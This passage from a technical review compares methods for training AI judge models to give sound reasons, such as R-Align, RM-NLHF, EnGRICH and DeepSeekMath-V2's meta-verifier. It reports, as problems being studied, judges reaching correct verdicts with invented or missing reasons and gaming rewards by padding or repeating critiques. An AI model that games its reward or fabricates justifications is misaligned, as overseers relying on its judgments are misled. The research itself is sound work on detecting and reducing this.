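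The sickle-cell prompt shows how distillation may change a judge's reasons. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone gave 40% of the weight to relevance and 30% each to comprehensiveness and clarity, with no criterion for accuracy. It chose the bare list, praising it for covering symptoms commonly associated with the disease, whereas RM-R1 put accuracy first and rejected some of the items. Chen and colleagues attribute the better criteria to knowledge gained from distillation, but they picked this example themselves and cite no medical source for RM-R1's corrections.

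The filter checks only whether the verdicts are correct. Claude wrote the first drafts, and o3 replaced those with wrong verdicts. The paper doesn't describe any check of whether o3's reasons were true or whether Claude's correct verdicts rested on good reasons.

Filtering by success has another drawback, which Chen and colleagues prove in an appendix. Suppose that a judge can rely either on a superficial cue, such as length, or on the real quality of the answers. If the two disagree more often in failed judgments than in successful ones, then a set of successful judgments contains too few cases of disagreement. For example, say that 75% of judgments succeed, and that length and quality disagree in 20% of the successes and 60% of the failures. They disagree in 30% of all cases

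$$0.75 \times 0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 0.30$$

but in only 20% of the selected examples. The judge therefore sees fewer of the cases that would teach it not to trust length. This is an argument for following imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the judge also meets its own failures, and both RM-R1 and ReasonGRM do so.

### Arguments for the wrong answer

Think-J trains the judge on bad examples as well as good ones. Huang and colleagues first reduced 10,000 Skywork pairs to 707 that were difficult, varied and correctly labelled, and had DeepSeek-R1 judge them. R1 produces a long deliberation followed by a short explanation, and they kept only the explanation because they thought one key factor usually decides a comparison.

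Cutting the deliberation mattered more than $R^*$ did in ReasonGRM. After reinforcement learning, a judge built on Llama-3-8B scored 84.1 on RewardBench if it had first imitated the short explanations, and 78.7 if it had imitated the full output. It scored 80.8 with no examples to imitate, so imitating the full output lowered its score. This supports the idea that hesitant reasoning is poor training data, at least for a small model. It doesn't show that the short explanations are more accurate, and cutting the deliberation also discards any checking R1 did there.

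Huang and colleagues then trained two models on the 707 examples. The *judge* is given two answers and generates reasons and a verdict. The *critic* is given the answers and a verdict, and generates reasons for that verdict. When the judge is right, the critic is given the wrong verdict, and its reasons become an example to avoid. When the judge is wrong, the critic is given the right verdict, and its reasons become an example to imitate. Training with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then makes the good example in each pair more likely and the bad one less likely.

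The verdict alone decides which example counts as good. In the Moon-landing illustration, suppose the judge picks A and invents the misspelling of Armstrong's name. Its rationale becomes the good example. The critic, told to defend B, might write truthfully that B helpfully names the mission, but this remark becomes part of the bad example. Over many pairs, the judge learns to avoid arguments for worse answers, but the method doesn't train it to avoid false arguments for better ones.

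The bad examples improved verdicts. With Llama-3-8B, imitating correct judgments alone gave a score of 74.8, and adding the opposing arguments raised it to 83.2. Pairs built with the critic also worked better than pairs made by sampling the judge repeatedly, which gave 81.2. GRPO, with a reward for the verdict and a penalty for bad formatting, did slightly better, at 84.1. Huang and colleagues recommend GRPO, which is right for verdict accuracy, but they did not compare how the two methods affected the reasons given for verdicts.

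A developer could instead pair a well-reasoned correct judgment with a badly reasoned correct one, as Sun and colleagues did. This requires some way to check the reasoning.

### A filter for vague reasons

GRAM-R² comes closest to filtering the reasons themselves. Wang and colleagues start with about 40,500 pairs from HelpSteer3 for which people had written feedback and a comparison of the answers. From these they train a *preference-proving model*, which receives a pair and its label and writes a justification. It writes several for each pair, and a program scores each justification $z$ as follows:

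$$\text{score}(z) = -\,\frac{\log P(z \mid \text{pair, label})}{\log P(z)}$$

The numerator uses the probability of the justification when the model sees the case, and the denominator its probability when the model sees nothing. Scores are negative, and the best are closest to zero. A justification scores well if it is likely for this case and unlikely anywhere else. Invented numbers for the Moon-landing pair illustrate the effect:

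| Invented justification | $\log P$ with the case | $\log P$ without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is clearer and more helpful." | −8 | −10 | −0.80 |
| "B gives 1968 instead of 1969." | −12 | −30 | −0.40 |
| "B misspells Armstrong's name." | −15 | −30 | −0.50 |

The generic remark ranks last, even though it is the most likely of the three when the model sees the case. This is an advantage over $R^*$, because verdict-only training produced generic remarks in the controlled comparison described earlier. The fabrication still ranks above the generic remark because it, too, is specific to a question about the Moon landing. If the model had not written the sentence about the year, the program would have chosen the fabrication.

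Wang and colleagues used this method to write rationales for a million labelled pairs and trained a first version of the judge on them. They then ran three rounds of *self-training*, each on half a million unlabelled pairs. In each round, the judge picked the better answer, the preference-proving model explained the choice, and the judge trained on the result. Finally, they fine-tuned the judge on the human explanations in HelpSteer3.

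GRAM-R² gave more accurate verdicts than a generative judge trained on the same labelled data. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7 on RM-Bench and 81.0 on JudgeBench, compared with 79.2 and 76.9 for the other judge. The paper's headline gain of 6.9 points on RM-Bench is larger because it compares sixteen combined votes by GRAM-R² with the other judge's ordinary score. A 3-billion-parameter version roughly matched the DeepSeek-based RM-R1 judge, which is ten times its size. These gains come from the whole procedure, including far more data, so they do not show how much the filter for vague reasons contributed. As with ReasonGRM and Think-J, the tests check only the verdicts, not the reasons given for them.

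Self-training can also teach a judge to repeat its own mistakes. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues take a majority vote over several verdicts and drop those in which the judge has little confidence. They also discard rationales that are too long, do not address the chosen label or break the required format. These checks catch occasional errors but miss consistent bias. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will give the same verdict in every vote, and the preference-proving model will then write a specific, well-formed reason for it.

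## Does it help to reward agreement with a reference explanation?

Rewarding a judge for reasons that match a reference explanation reduces omissions. Judges trained this way name the deciding fact more often than judges trained on the verdict alone, and their verdicts are usually at least as accurate. In one test, the benefit was much smaller on a kind of text the judge had not trained on. These rewards do less to prevent fabrication, because most of them depend mainly on whether the expected reasons are present and little on what else the judge wrote.

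### A score for a ranked list of reasons

Wang and colleagues, who introduced rationale consistency, also used their lists of human reasons for training. As in their test, the judge lists its own reasons in order of importance, and another model, here a small Qwen3 model, matches the two lists. A formula called *average precision* then converts the matches into a score:

$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

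Here $|H|$ is the number of human points, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match.

Take the earlier advertisement case, in which the experts made four points. Suppose a judge writes that answer A never names Tips, that B's emoji look modern, and that A breaks the character limit. The reasons at ranks 1 and 3 match. At rank 1, one reason out of one matches, and at rank 3, two out of three do, so the score is

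$$\frac{1 + 2/3}{4} \approx 0.42$$

The score would rise to 0.50 if the judge moved the emoji remark to the end, and fall to 0.29 if it put the remark first. A simple count would give 0.50 in all three cases because the judge finds two of the four points each time, but average precision also rewards it for putting those points first.

The score is then multiplied by 1 if the verdict is correct and by 0 if it is wrong, so a judge that gives all four reasons but wrongly picks A scores 0.

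### A pass or a fail

R-Align, the method of Lai and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and the rationale passes a check by a *meta-judge*, and 0 otherwise. The meta-judge is a model that grades rationales instead of answers. It follows the same three steps used to compute the spurious correctness figures: it identifies the deciding facts in the reference, looks for them in the judge's rationale, and passes or fails the rationale as a whole.

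Gemini-3-Pro was too expensive to call for every judgment during training, so Lai and colleagues compared four open models with it and chose GPT-OSS-120B. Measured against Gemini's grades, its grades had F1 scores of 84 to 91, depending on the dataset.

When GPT-OSS-120B itself judged responses on HelpSteer3, it gave faulty reasons for 37.9% of its correct verdicts. Checking a rationale against a reference is evidently easier than finding the decisive fact without one, which is much of the appeal of using references.

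### A bonus for resembling human critiques

The third method, RM-NLHF, comes from a different team, Wang and colleagues, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They first tested how well models can tell good critiques from bad ones. They labelled 49 critiques by hand, then had models either grade each critique directly or compare its main arguments with those in a human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 36 of the 49 correctly when it graded directly and 45 when it compared arguments. The cheaper GPT-5-mini went from 24 to 42. The sample is small, but comparing arguments was much more accurate for both models.

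They used GPT-5-mini for training. It counts the main arguments in both critiques and computes an F1 score, which is high only if the judge's critique contains most of the human arguments and few others. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda\, b & \text{if the verdict is correct} \end{cases}$$

where $b$ is 1 if the F1 score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. A correct verdict with poor reasons therefore still earns 1.

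Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second model called MetaRM predicts the reward for the judge's critique without a reference. MetaRM is a scalar reward model built from a copy of the judge and trained on the pairs with human critiques, where the correct reward is known. Each training step updates MetaRM before it scores anything, because the judge's critiques change during training and an older version would score them less accurately.

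In a trial with human critiques for half the pairs, giving the bonus only on those pairs, without MetaRM, did worse than rewarding verdicts alone. Using MetaRM did about as well as having human critiques for every pair. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse result to conflicting signals from the two halves of the data, but they did not test this explanation.

### The eight judgments again

The earlier example had eight judgments of one pair. Six reached the correct verdict, but only two of those six had good reasons. The table shows how strongly GRPO would reinforce or discourage each kind under three rewards. (Lai and colleagues trained with PPO, so for R-Align the figures are only an illustration.)

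| Judgments | Number | Verdict only | Good reasons also required | Bonus for good reasons, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, good reasons | 2 | +0.58 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Correct verdict, bad reasons | 4 | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict | 2 | −1.73 | −0.58 | −1.41 |

Only the two well-reasoned judgments now gain. The middle column applies to R-Align, and also to average precision if the good rationales all get the same score and the bad ones get zero. The judge can also learn from a group in which all eight verdicts are correct, as long as the rationales differ.

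One drawback of requiring good reasons is that a correct verdict with bad reasons earns 0, the same as a wrong verdict. On a hard pair, where none of the eight rationales matches the reference, every reward is 0, so the judge doesn't even learn which answer was better. The bonus in RM-NLHF avoids this problem but is more lenient, and with a smaller $\lambda$, such as 0.5, the four badly reasoned judgments would gain slightly.

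### Why the verdict still has to count

Wang and colleagues tried rewarding only the judge's reasons, scored by average precision, and its verdicts came to contradict those reasons. The reward didn't depend on the final verdict, so training did nothing to keep the two consistent. This is the reverse of the problem with verdict-only training. Wang and colleagues report the failure in a short note without saying how often it happened.

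Giving a judge partial credit for good reasons after a wrong verdict also hurts training, though less. When the RM-NLHF judge could earn the bonus even when its verdict was wrong, its average accuracy fell by 0.6 points, and late in training its critiques stopped becoming more like the human ones.

*RightDiff*, by Chen and colleagues, offers a more direct comparison. Its judge lists the differences between two answers, turns the important ones into criteria and applies them. The reward multiplies the correctness of the verdict by the judge's agreement with reference evidence. When Chen and colleagues added the two parts instead, spurious correctness rose from 5.1% to 10.2%, and accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. They explain that adding lets the judge earn reward for plausible commentary even when it picks the wrong answer.

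### Do the verdicts improve?

Wang and colleagues trained judges of two sizes on HelpSteer3, each once with the verdict-only reward and once with average precision multiplied by the verdict. Everything else stayed the same. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge and benchmark | Verdict only | Verdict × average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
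| Qwen3-14B, average | 76.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average | 80.3 | 84.6 |

These are large gains for a change that affects only the reward. The 30-billion-parameter judge averaged 84.6, also beating GRAM-R², which was trained on over a million examples and averaged 83.4. Much of the judge's improvement was on code, where its JudgeBench accuracy rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, but it didn't improve in maths. Wang and colleagues infer that a judge learns to assess code correctness reliably from the experts' specific criticisms, but not from verdicts alone.

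R-Align changed verdict accuracy much less. The 14-billion-parameter judge reached 92.0% accuracy on RewardBench 2 with R-Align, compared with 88.1% with verdict-only training. In the other five comparisons, which covered two judge sizes and three datasets, the difference was under one percentage point, and in one of them R-Align was slightly less accurate.

RM-NLHF's bonus for agreeing with a reference explanation helps, but less than its paper reports. The paper gives its 7-billion-parameter judge an overall score of 64.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6 for the same judge without the bonus. The seven published scores for the full method average only 63.4, so the bonus added 1.9 points, not 3.2. It raised the score on all seven benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 73.0, ahead of comparable versions of RM-R1 (70.4) and RRM (70.1), but those judges had different training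 data.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison by another team, found almost no gain from either human-critique method. The team trained judges on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques. They reimplemented both earlier rewards and added their own, which compares critiques with key points learned from human critiques. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

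| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The result in the second row isn't quite a failure, because the judge trained on only the 12,000 pairs that had the human reasons this reward needs, and it nearly matched a judge trained on five times as many. RM-NLHF used all 60,000 pairs, so a smaller training set can't explain its result. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned the older ones as carefully as their inventors did. Still, a developer who adopts one of these rewards can't assume it will produce the six-point gain that Wang and colleagues got with their 14-billion-parameter judge.

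EnGRICH's success suggests that rewarding agreement with a reference explanation is a sound idea, but that its success depends on how developers implement it. Some of EnGRICH's advantage comes from another technique, in which the judge revises one of its judgments with the key points in view when all its judgments of a pair are wrong. Removing only the reward for good reasons lowered the Gemma judge's average by 2.2 points.

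### Do the reasons improve?

The evidence here is stronger. Training with average precision raised the judge's rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.2505 to 0.3718, whereas verdict-only training lowered it. Longer lists can't explain the rise, because the test fixes their length. A different model, DeepSeek-R1, did the matching in the test, so the judge had not simply overfit to the model that rewarded it during training.

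The score on creative writing, which was new to the judge, rose only from 0.2385 to 0.2526. Verdict-only training had also lowered this score, so the new reward mainly prevented a loss on unfamiliar text. The judge may have learned what HelpSteer3's experts often complain about more than how to find the decisive fact in any text. But the creative-writing test also had different annotators, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the change of subject.

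The kinds of reasons changed too. Wang and colleagues classed 98.7% of the judge's reasons as grounded in concrete evidence and 0.05% as single-sided praise. After verdict-only training, 61.97% were single-sided praise. The drop in praise is less impressive than it looks, because the human lists contain only criticisms.

R-Align reduced spurious correctness in every comparison, including those where verdict-only training had increased it. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts whose rationale failed the check.

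| Judge and test | Before training | Verdict only | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, RewardBench 2 | 20.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, PPE-Preference | 36.9 | 45.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench 2 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, PPE-Preference | 45.2 | 47.4 | 34.9 |

A rate of 29.2% is still high. GPT-5 with thinking had 11.7% on the same test without this training. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the training references and also supplied the test's references and grades, so the judge may partly have learned to emphasise the same points as Gemini-3-Pro's references. HelpSteer3 is the best check for this because its references summarise human comments. The improvement there was as large as anywhere else except PPE-Preference.

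Two later studies had similar results. In *EnGRICH*, adding the reward for good reasons lowered the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1% for the Gemma judge. In *RightDiff*, an 8-billion-parameter judge recovered 79.6% of the core evidence on HelpSteer3 and had a spurious correctness of 4.6%, compared with 54.1% and 22.5% after verdict-only training. These percentages aren't comparable with R-Align's because the references and grading were different.

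### An invented reason can cost nothing

All these figures mostly measure whether the judge included the expected reasons. None of the studies counted false claims before and after training.

Average precision has this weakness. Suppose the advertisement judge puts its two matching reasons first and scores 0.50. It can then falsely add that answer A misspells a word, insults the reader and is in French. The score stays at 0.50, because only matches add to it and the later reasons don't change the ranks of the earlier ones. An invention placed between the two matches would lower the score to 0.42, just as the harmless remark about emoji did. The model that matches the lists can't distinguish an invention from a harmless remark, because it is given only the lists and not the answers.

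Adding reasons to the end of the list can never lower the score, and one of them might match the reference. Wang and colleagues fixed the length of the list for testing but not for training, so training could reward their judge for padding it. They don't report whether the judge padded its lists.

Other judges did pad their critiques. RM-NLHF first rewarded *recall*, the share of human arguments that the judge finds. The judge learned to write far too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark accuracy fell. F1 discourages padding, but after long training the judge began repeating the same critique, and its verdicts got worse. RM-NLHF then had GPT-5-mini check for repetition first and score repetitive critiques 0.

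*RightDiff* limits the number of reasons that count. If the reference contains three pieces of evidence, only the judge's first three claims can earn reward. The judge listed an average of 3.3 differences per pair with this cap and 8.1 without it. Spurious correctness was also slightly higher without the cap (6.8% vs. 5.1%). The cap removes the incentive to pad the list, but it doesn't penalise made-up claims beyond the limit.

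F1 penalises extra arguments, true or false. If the human critique names a fatal error, GPT-5-mini treats that as the only argument that matters. A judge that names the error and one other main argument has an F1 score of 0.67 and gets the bonus. With two other arguments, even valid ones, the score is exactly 0.5 and the judge gets no bonus. The judge therefore learns to be brief, which may reduce fabrication as a side effect.

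*EnGRICH* comes closest to treating the two errors separately. A model labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. With four key points, a judge that gets two right and omits two scores 0.67, and one that gets two right and misstates two scores 0.50. Silence is therefore better than a false statement. But $e$ counts only false statements about the listed points, so the formula ignores an invented error in some other part of the answer.

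| Reward | What an extra invented reason costs |
|---|---|
| Average precision | Nothing after the last match, a little before it |
| R-Align | The whole reward, if the meta-judge notices and objects |
| RM-NLHF | Possibly the bonus, if it counts as a main argument |
| RightDiff | Nothing after the cap; before it, one of the places that count |
| EnGRICH | Nothing, unless it misstates a listed point |

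Only R-Align's instructions require the meta-judge to reject invented reasons in general. The meta-judge also sees both answers, so it could notice that answer A is not in French. But its main task is to look for the reference's key facts, and Lai and colleagues did not test how often it rejects a rationale that contains both those facts and an invented reason.

### Who writes the references?

Human explanations are expensive, and most preference datasets contain only labels. Wang and colleagues argue that their list format adds little work. Careful annotation projects already ask for reasons, because people label more accurately when they must justify their choices, so annotators would only have to organise those reasons into separate points. That holds for new projects of this kind, but it doesn't help with the many existing datasets that lack reasons. In their limitations section, they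 accept that the method is hard to scale because it needs high-quality human annotation. They also doubt that models can replace the annotators yet, because even the best models missed many of the experts' points.

MetaRM and EnGRICH are two ways to use fewer explanations. Li and colleagues varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000. Even a few thousand helped, though accuracy and critique quality rose with each increase. Checking the explanations also slows training moderately. With RM-NLHF, each training step took 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer for the larger one, and the fees for GPT-5-mini were extra.

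Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write most of their references, and they acknowledge that this limits the method to what Gemini-3-Pro can work out. For most pairs, Gemini-3-Pro had to justify the given label, so if the label is wrong, the judge is rewarded for finding the same faulty justification. For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro had to accept the errors that experts reported as real, so the judge may have to repeat an expert's mistake to earn its reward.

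*RightDiff* reduces the first of these risks by hiding the label. A large Qwen model lists the differences between two answers, writes criteria from that list without seeing the full answers, and then applies them. Chen and colleagues discard the result if the verdict disagrees with the label or if a quotation does not appear word for word in the answers. The quotation check removes invented quotations, but not false claims about the outside world. Filtering by label also removes every pair on which the Qwen model disagrees with the annotators, and some of those may be the pairs where a judge most needs guidance.

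### Good reasons that the reference lacks

A judge may find a valid reason that the reference does not contain. Lai and colleagues reply that strong models rarely fail the check, but this is more reassuring for a test than for training. Rejecting a valid reason in a test makes one judge's score slightly unfair, while doing so in training trains the judge not to give that reason again.

The risk depends on the reward. A correct verdict with a valid but unexpected reason earns nothing under R-Align, the same as a wrong verdict, but loses only the bonus under RM-NLHF. RM-NLHF also warns that the people who wrote HelpSteer3's critiques may not share the preferences of people in other regions or cultures. If so, a judge trained on those critiques would learn to overlook reasons that matter elsewhere.

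Reference explanations work best when a case has one decisive fact that any careful reader would find, such as a bug or a broken limit. They are harder to defend for a poem or a letter of condolence, where good readers may disagree about what matters. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by training without them and scoring each rationale on its own evidence and argument.

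## Can another model check the reasons without a reference explanation?

A second model can check a judge's reasons without a reference explanation. This works better against fabrication than omission, because the checker can test claims already in the rationale but has to find missing facts itself. The main method for open-ended comparisons uses a model that finds only about 30% of the issues people identify, but training judges with it still improves their reasons.

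### Invented errors in proofs

Mathematical proofs suit this kind of checking, because an alleged error is either in the proof or not. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a *verifier*, a judge that grades one proof at a time. It describes the errors it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Experts had scored the training proofs in the same way, and the first reward measured how close the verifier came:

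$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Here $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the expert's. Shao and colleagues point out that the verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the errors.

To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's written analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* to predict these grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and checks whether the alleged errors exist and justify the score. R-Align's meta-judge, by contrast, compares a rationale with a reference. The verifier's reward then became a product:

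$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. The table shows how the grading rules apply to five invented analyses of a proof that an expert scored 0. All five analyses have the required form.

| Invented analysis | Score given | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
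| Names the fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the fatal error and invents another | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only invents an error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names only a real minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the meta-verifier, the first three would all have earned 1.

The meta-verifier's instructions deal almost entirely with fabrication. They tell it to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones, and to ignore any praise. An omission therefore lowers the reward only if it leads to the wrong score. If a proof has two fatal errors, a verifier that names one and praises the step containing the other can still earn the full reward.

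On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that provided the training reward also graded the analyses, so some of the rise may reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The paper doesn't report expert grades for the same analyses. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a later system whose developers used a meta-verification prompt only to generate fine-tuning examples, not while the system was solving problems.

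### Is it easier to check an error than to find one?

Meta-verification is based on the assumption that checking an alleged error is easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues tested this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), using the open model gpt-oss-120b on research-level mathematics. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random faulty item as more suspect than a random sound one (0.5 is guessing). The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged single proposed errors. Some of the proposed errors may have been easy to dismiss, which may explain part of the gap.

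The full system, OSVerify, provides better evidence. A *proposer* reads the solution as a whole, then in smaller and smaller parts, and lists possible errors. A *validator* classifies each one as substantial, minor or not real, and the system rejects the solution if the validator confirms a substantial error. Searching widely reduces omissions but produces fabrications, which the validator removes. With wrongful rejections limited to 5% of valid solutions, OSVerify caught 58.0% of the invalid ones, compared with 35.9% when the same model voted repeatedly on whole solutions.

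Nie and colleagues also trained the validator on real and false alarms. The training helped most on a set of Putnam competition problems when the system wasn't allowed to reject any valid solutions. Under that rule, the untrained system couldn't reject any invalid solutions, while the trained one rejected 85.8% of them. On another set, training made almost no difference.

People also find it easier to review criticism than to work out an answer from scratch. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave school mathematics questions to 32 graduates. They answered 66.3% correctly on their own, 82.5% when they reviewed two other people's answers, and 90.6% when they also had two critiques of those answers. A majority vote of separate answers, which took about the same total effort as the critique stage, gave only 81.8%. The model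 Qwen2.5-72B gained almost nothing on a harder set of questions, scoring 63.3%, 61.7% and 64.1% at the same three stages. It is an old model, but its results suggest that models don't automatically benefit from criticism as people do.

### Can repeated checks find what one check misses?

Shao and colleagues dealt with omissions by running the verifier many times on each new proof to produce several analyses. A vote across several runs of the meta-verifier then determined whether the errors in each analysis were real. If enough confirmed analyses gave the lowest score, that score became the proof's label. If no analysis contained a confirmed error, the label was 1. They sent the remaining proofs to experts or dropped them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

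Sixteen independent analyses that each have a 20% chance of finding a subtle flaw would together find it 97% of the time. The gain is smaller when the same model writes them all, because it tends to miss the same things each time. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) test repeated checks on university-level proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. Their system accepts a proof only if eight separate checks by the same verifier all accept it. They also rewarded the verifier for agreeing with experts' written findings, so unlike Shao and colleagues, they used a reference. The table shows the effect of each addition on 94 held-out proofs, in percent. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, which is low if either is low.

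| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| Plus more expert-labelled proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Plus repaired, valid proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Plus eight checks | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

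Rewarding the reasons added 2.6 points over rewarding the verdict alone, but with so few proofs the difference could be due to chance. The largest gain came from adding valid proofs, because most of the expert-labelled proofs were flawed and had made the verifier reject proofs too often.

The eight checks reduced the share of invalid proofs that got through from 23% to 15%. If each check had an independent 23% chance of missing an error, almost no invalid proof would have passed all eight. Repeating the check therefore helps, but the verifier repeatedly misses some errors. Repetition also makes it more likely that a valid proof will be rejected, since one invented fatal error in any of the eight checks is enough. In this test, the share of valid proofs accepted fell by only two points.

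Kong and colleagues also graded the reasons given by general-purpose models from 2026. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its reasons also had to agree with the experts' findings, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had inadequate reasons. The grader, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time when it had the experts' findings. When it acted as a verifier without those findings, it rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs.

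Another option is to have a model review its own check. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a model look for errors it had missed or wrongly flagged, then revise its analysis. They compared this with voting over sixteen separate analyses, and trained judges on the resulting labels. Judges trained on the labels from step-by-step votes scored 67.5 on a benchmark for locating the first wrong step, compared with 63.9 for a single analysis. Self-review added little or nothing once the model had voted. It raised the score from 66.6 to 66.9 when the model voted only on the final verdict, and lowered it from 65.0 to 63.7 for judges that wrote reasons.

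### Marking an error instead of describing it

When a judge marks an error in an image, a program can check the location without reading an explanation. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges to decide whether an image matches its prompt and to draw a box around anything that doesn't. The reward for the box is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. A box that encloses the correct one and has twice its area scores 0.5. A box around the whole image scores close to 0 if the error is small, so the judge can't earn a high reward by marking everything.

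This worked as well as having a small language model compare written explanations. Two judges trained with boxes reached 66.1% and 67.1% accuracy, and the same two reached 66.2% and 67.0% when trained with explanations. Scoring a box took about 0.02 milliseconds, compared with 20 milliseconds for an explanation.

Rewarding the verdict and the box in separate exercises raised accuracy by another 0.7 to 0.9 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that with a combined reward, the judge learns about location only when its verdict is right, so a weak judge learns little about it at first. This is consistent with the earlier finding that multiplying the rewards for reasons and verdict works better than adding them, because in separate exercises a good box can't make up for a wrong verdict.

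The method still needs people or another model to draw the correct boxes, so it replaces the reference explanation with a simpler kind of reference. It also checks only where the error is, so a judge could mark the flawed hand in a picture but misidentify the flaw.

### Scoring a comparison on its own evidence

Most comparisons of text have no single error to mark. Sun and colleagues therefore score the rationale as an argument, using the soundness, coverage and decision support scores described earlier. In their method, DeCert, the judge makes an observation about each answer under every criterion it uses, picks the better answer on that criterion, and then gives its verdict. The criterion weights are fixed in advance. For code and science, they are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity.

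**Soundness** targets fabrication. A verifier rates from 0 to 1 whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claim follows from those it builds on. A conclusion can't be rated higher than its weakest premise, and a criterion's score $s_k$ is that of its weakest claim. With $\omega_k$ as the weight of criterion $k$,

$$\text{soundness} = \prod_k s_k^{\,\omega_k}$$

A criterion that the judge doesn't mention counts as 1, so soundness doesn't penalise silence.

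**Coverage** targets omission. GPT-4o-mini reads the prompt and both answers, but not the rationale or the verdict, and lists up to six issues that should affect the decision. It gives each issue an importance $\rho_t$ from 1 to 3. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_t \rho_t\, m_t\, q_t}{\sum_t \rho_t}$$

where $m_t$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how well a claim in the rationale matches the issue, and $q_t$ is the rating of that claim. As in rationale consistency, each claim can match only one issue.

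**Decision support** measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. It assumes that every unsettled criterion would favour the other answer. In simplified form,

$$\text{decision support} = \frac{1 + W_{\text{for}} - W_{\text{against}}}{2}$$

where $W_{\text{for}}$ is the total weight of the criteria that verified claims settle in favour of the chosen answer, and $W_{\text{against}}$ is the weight of those that favour the other answer or remain unsettled. A verified tie counts for neither side.

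The earlier question about how long light takes to travel a given distance can show how these scores work. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours, and answer B gives about five minutes. Suppose a judge prefers A and makes three claims:

- On correctness, B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply. This is true.
- On instructions, the question asks for hours but B ends with minutes. This is true.
- On completeness, B never states the speed of light. This is false, and the verifier rates it 0.25.

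The judge doesn't mention clarity. Soundness is $0.25^{0.20}$, or 0.76. If the issue list contains the wrong conversion (importance 3), the wrong unit (1) and A's clear working (2), the judge covers 4 out of 6, or 0.67. The two true claims settle criteria worth 0.65 for A and leave 0.35 unsettled, so decision support is also 0.65. The total score is the geometric mean:

$$(0.76 \times 0.67 \times 0.65)^{1/3} \approx 0.69$$

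Unlike an ordinary average, the geometric mean is close to zero if any one of the three scores is.

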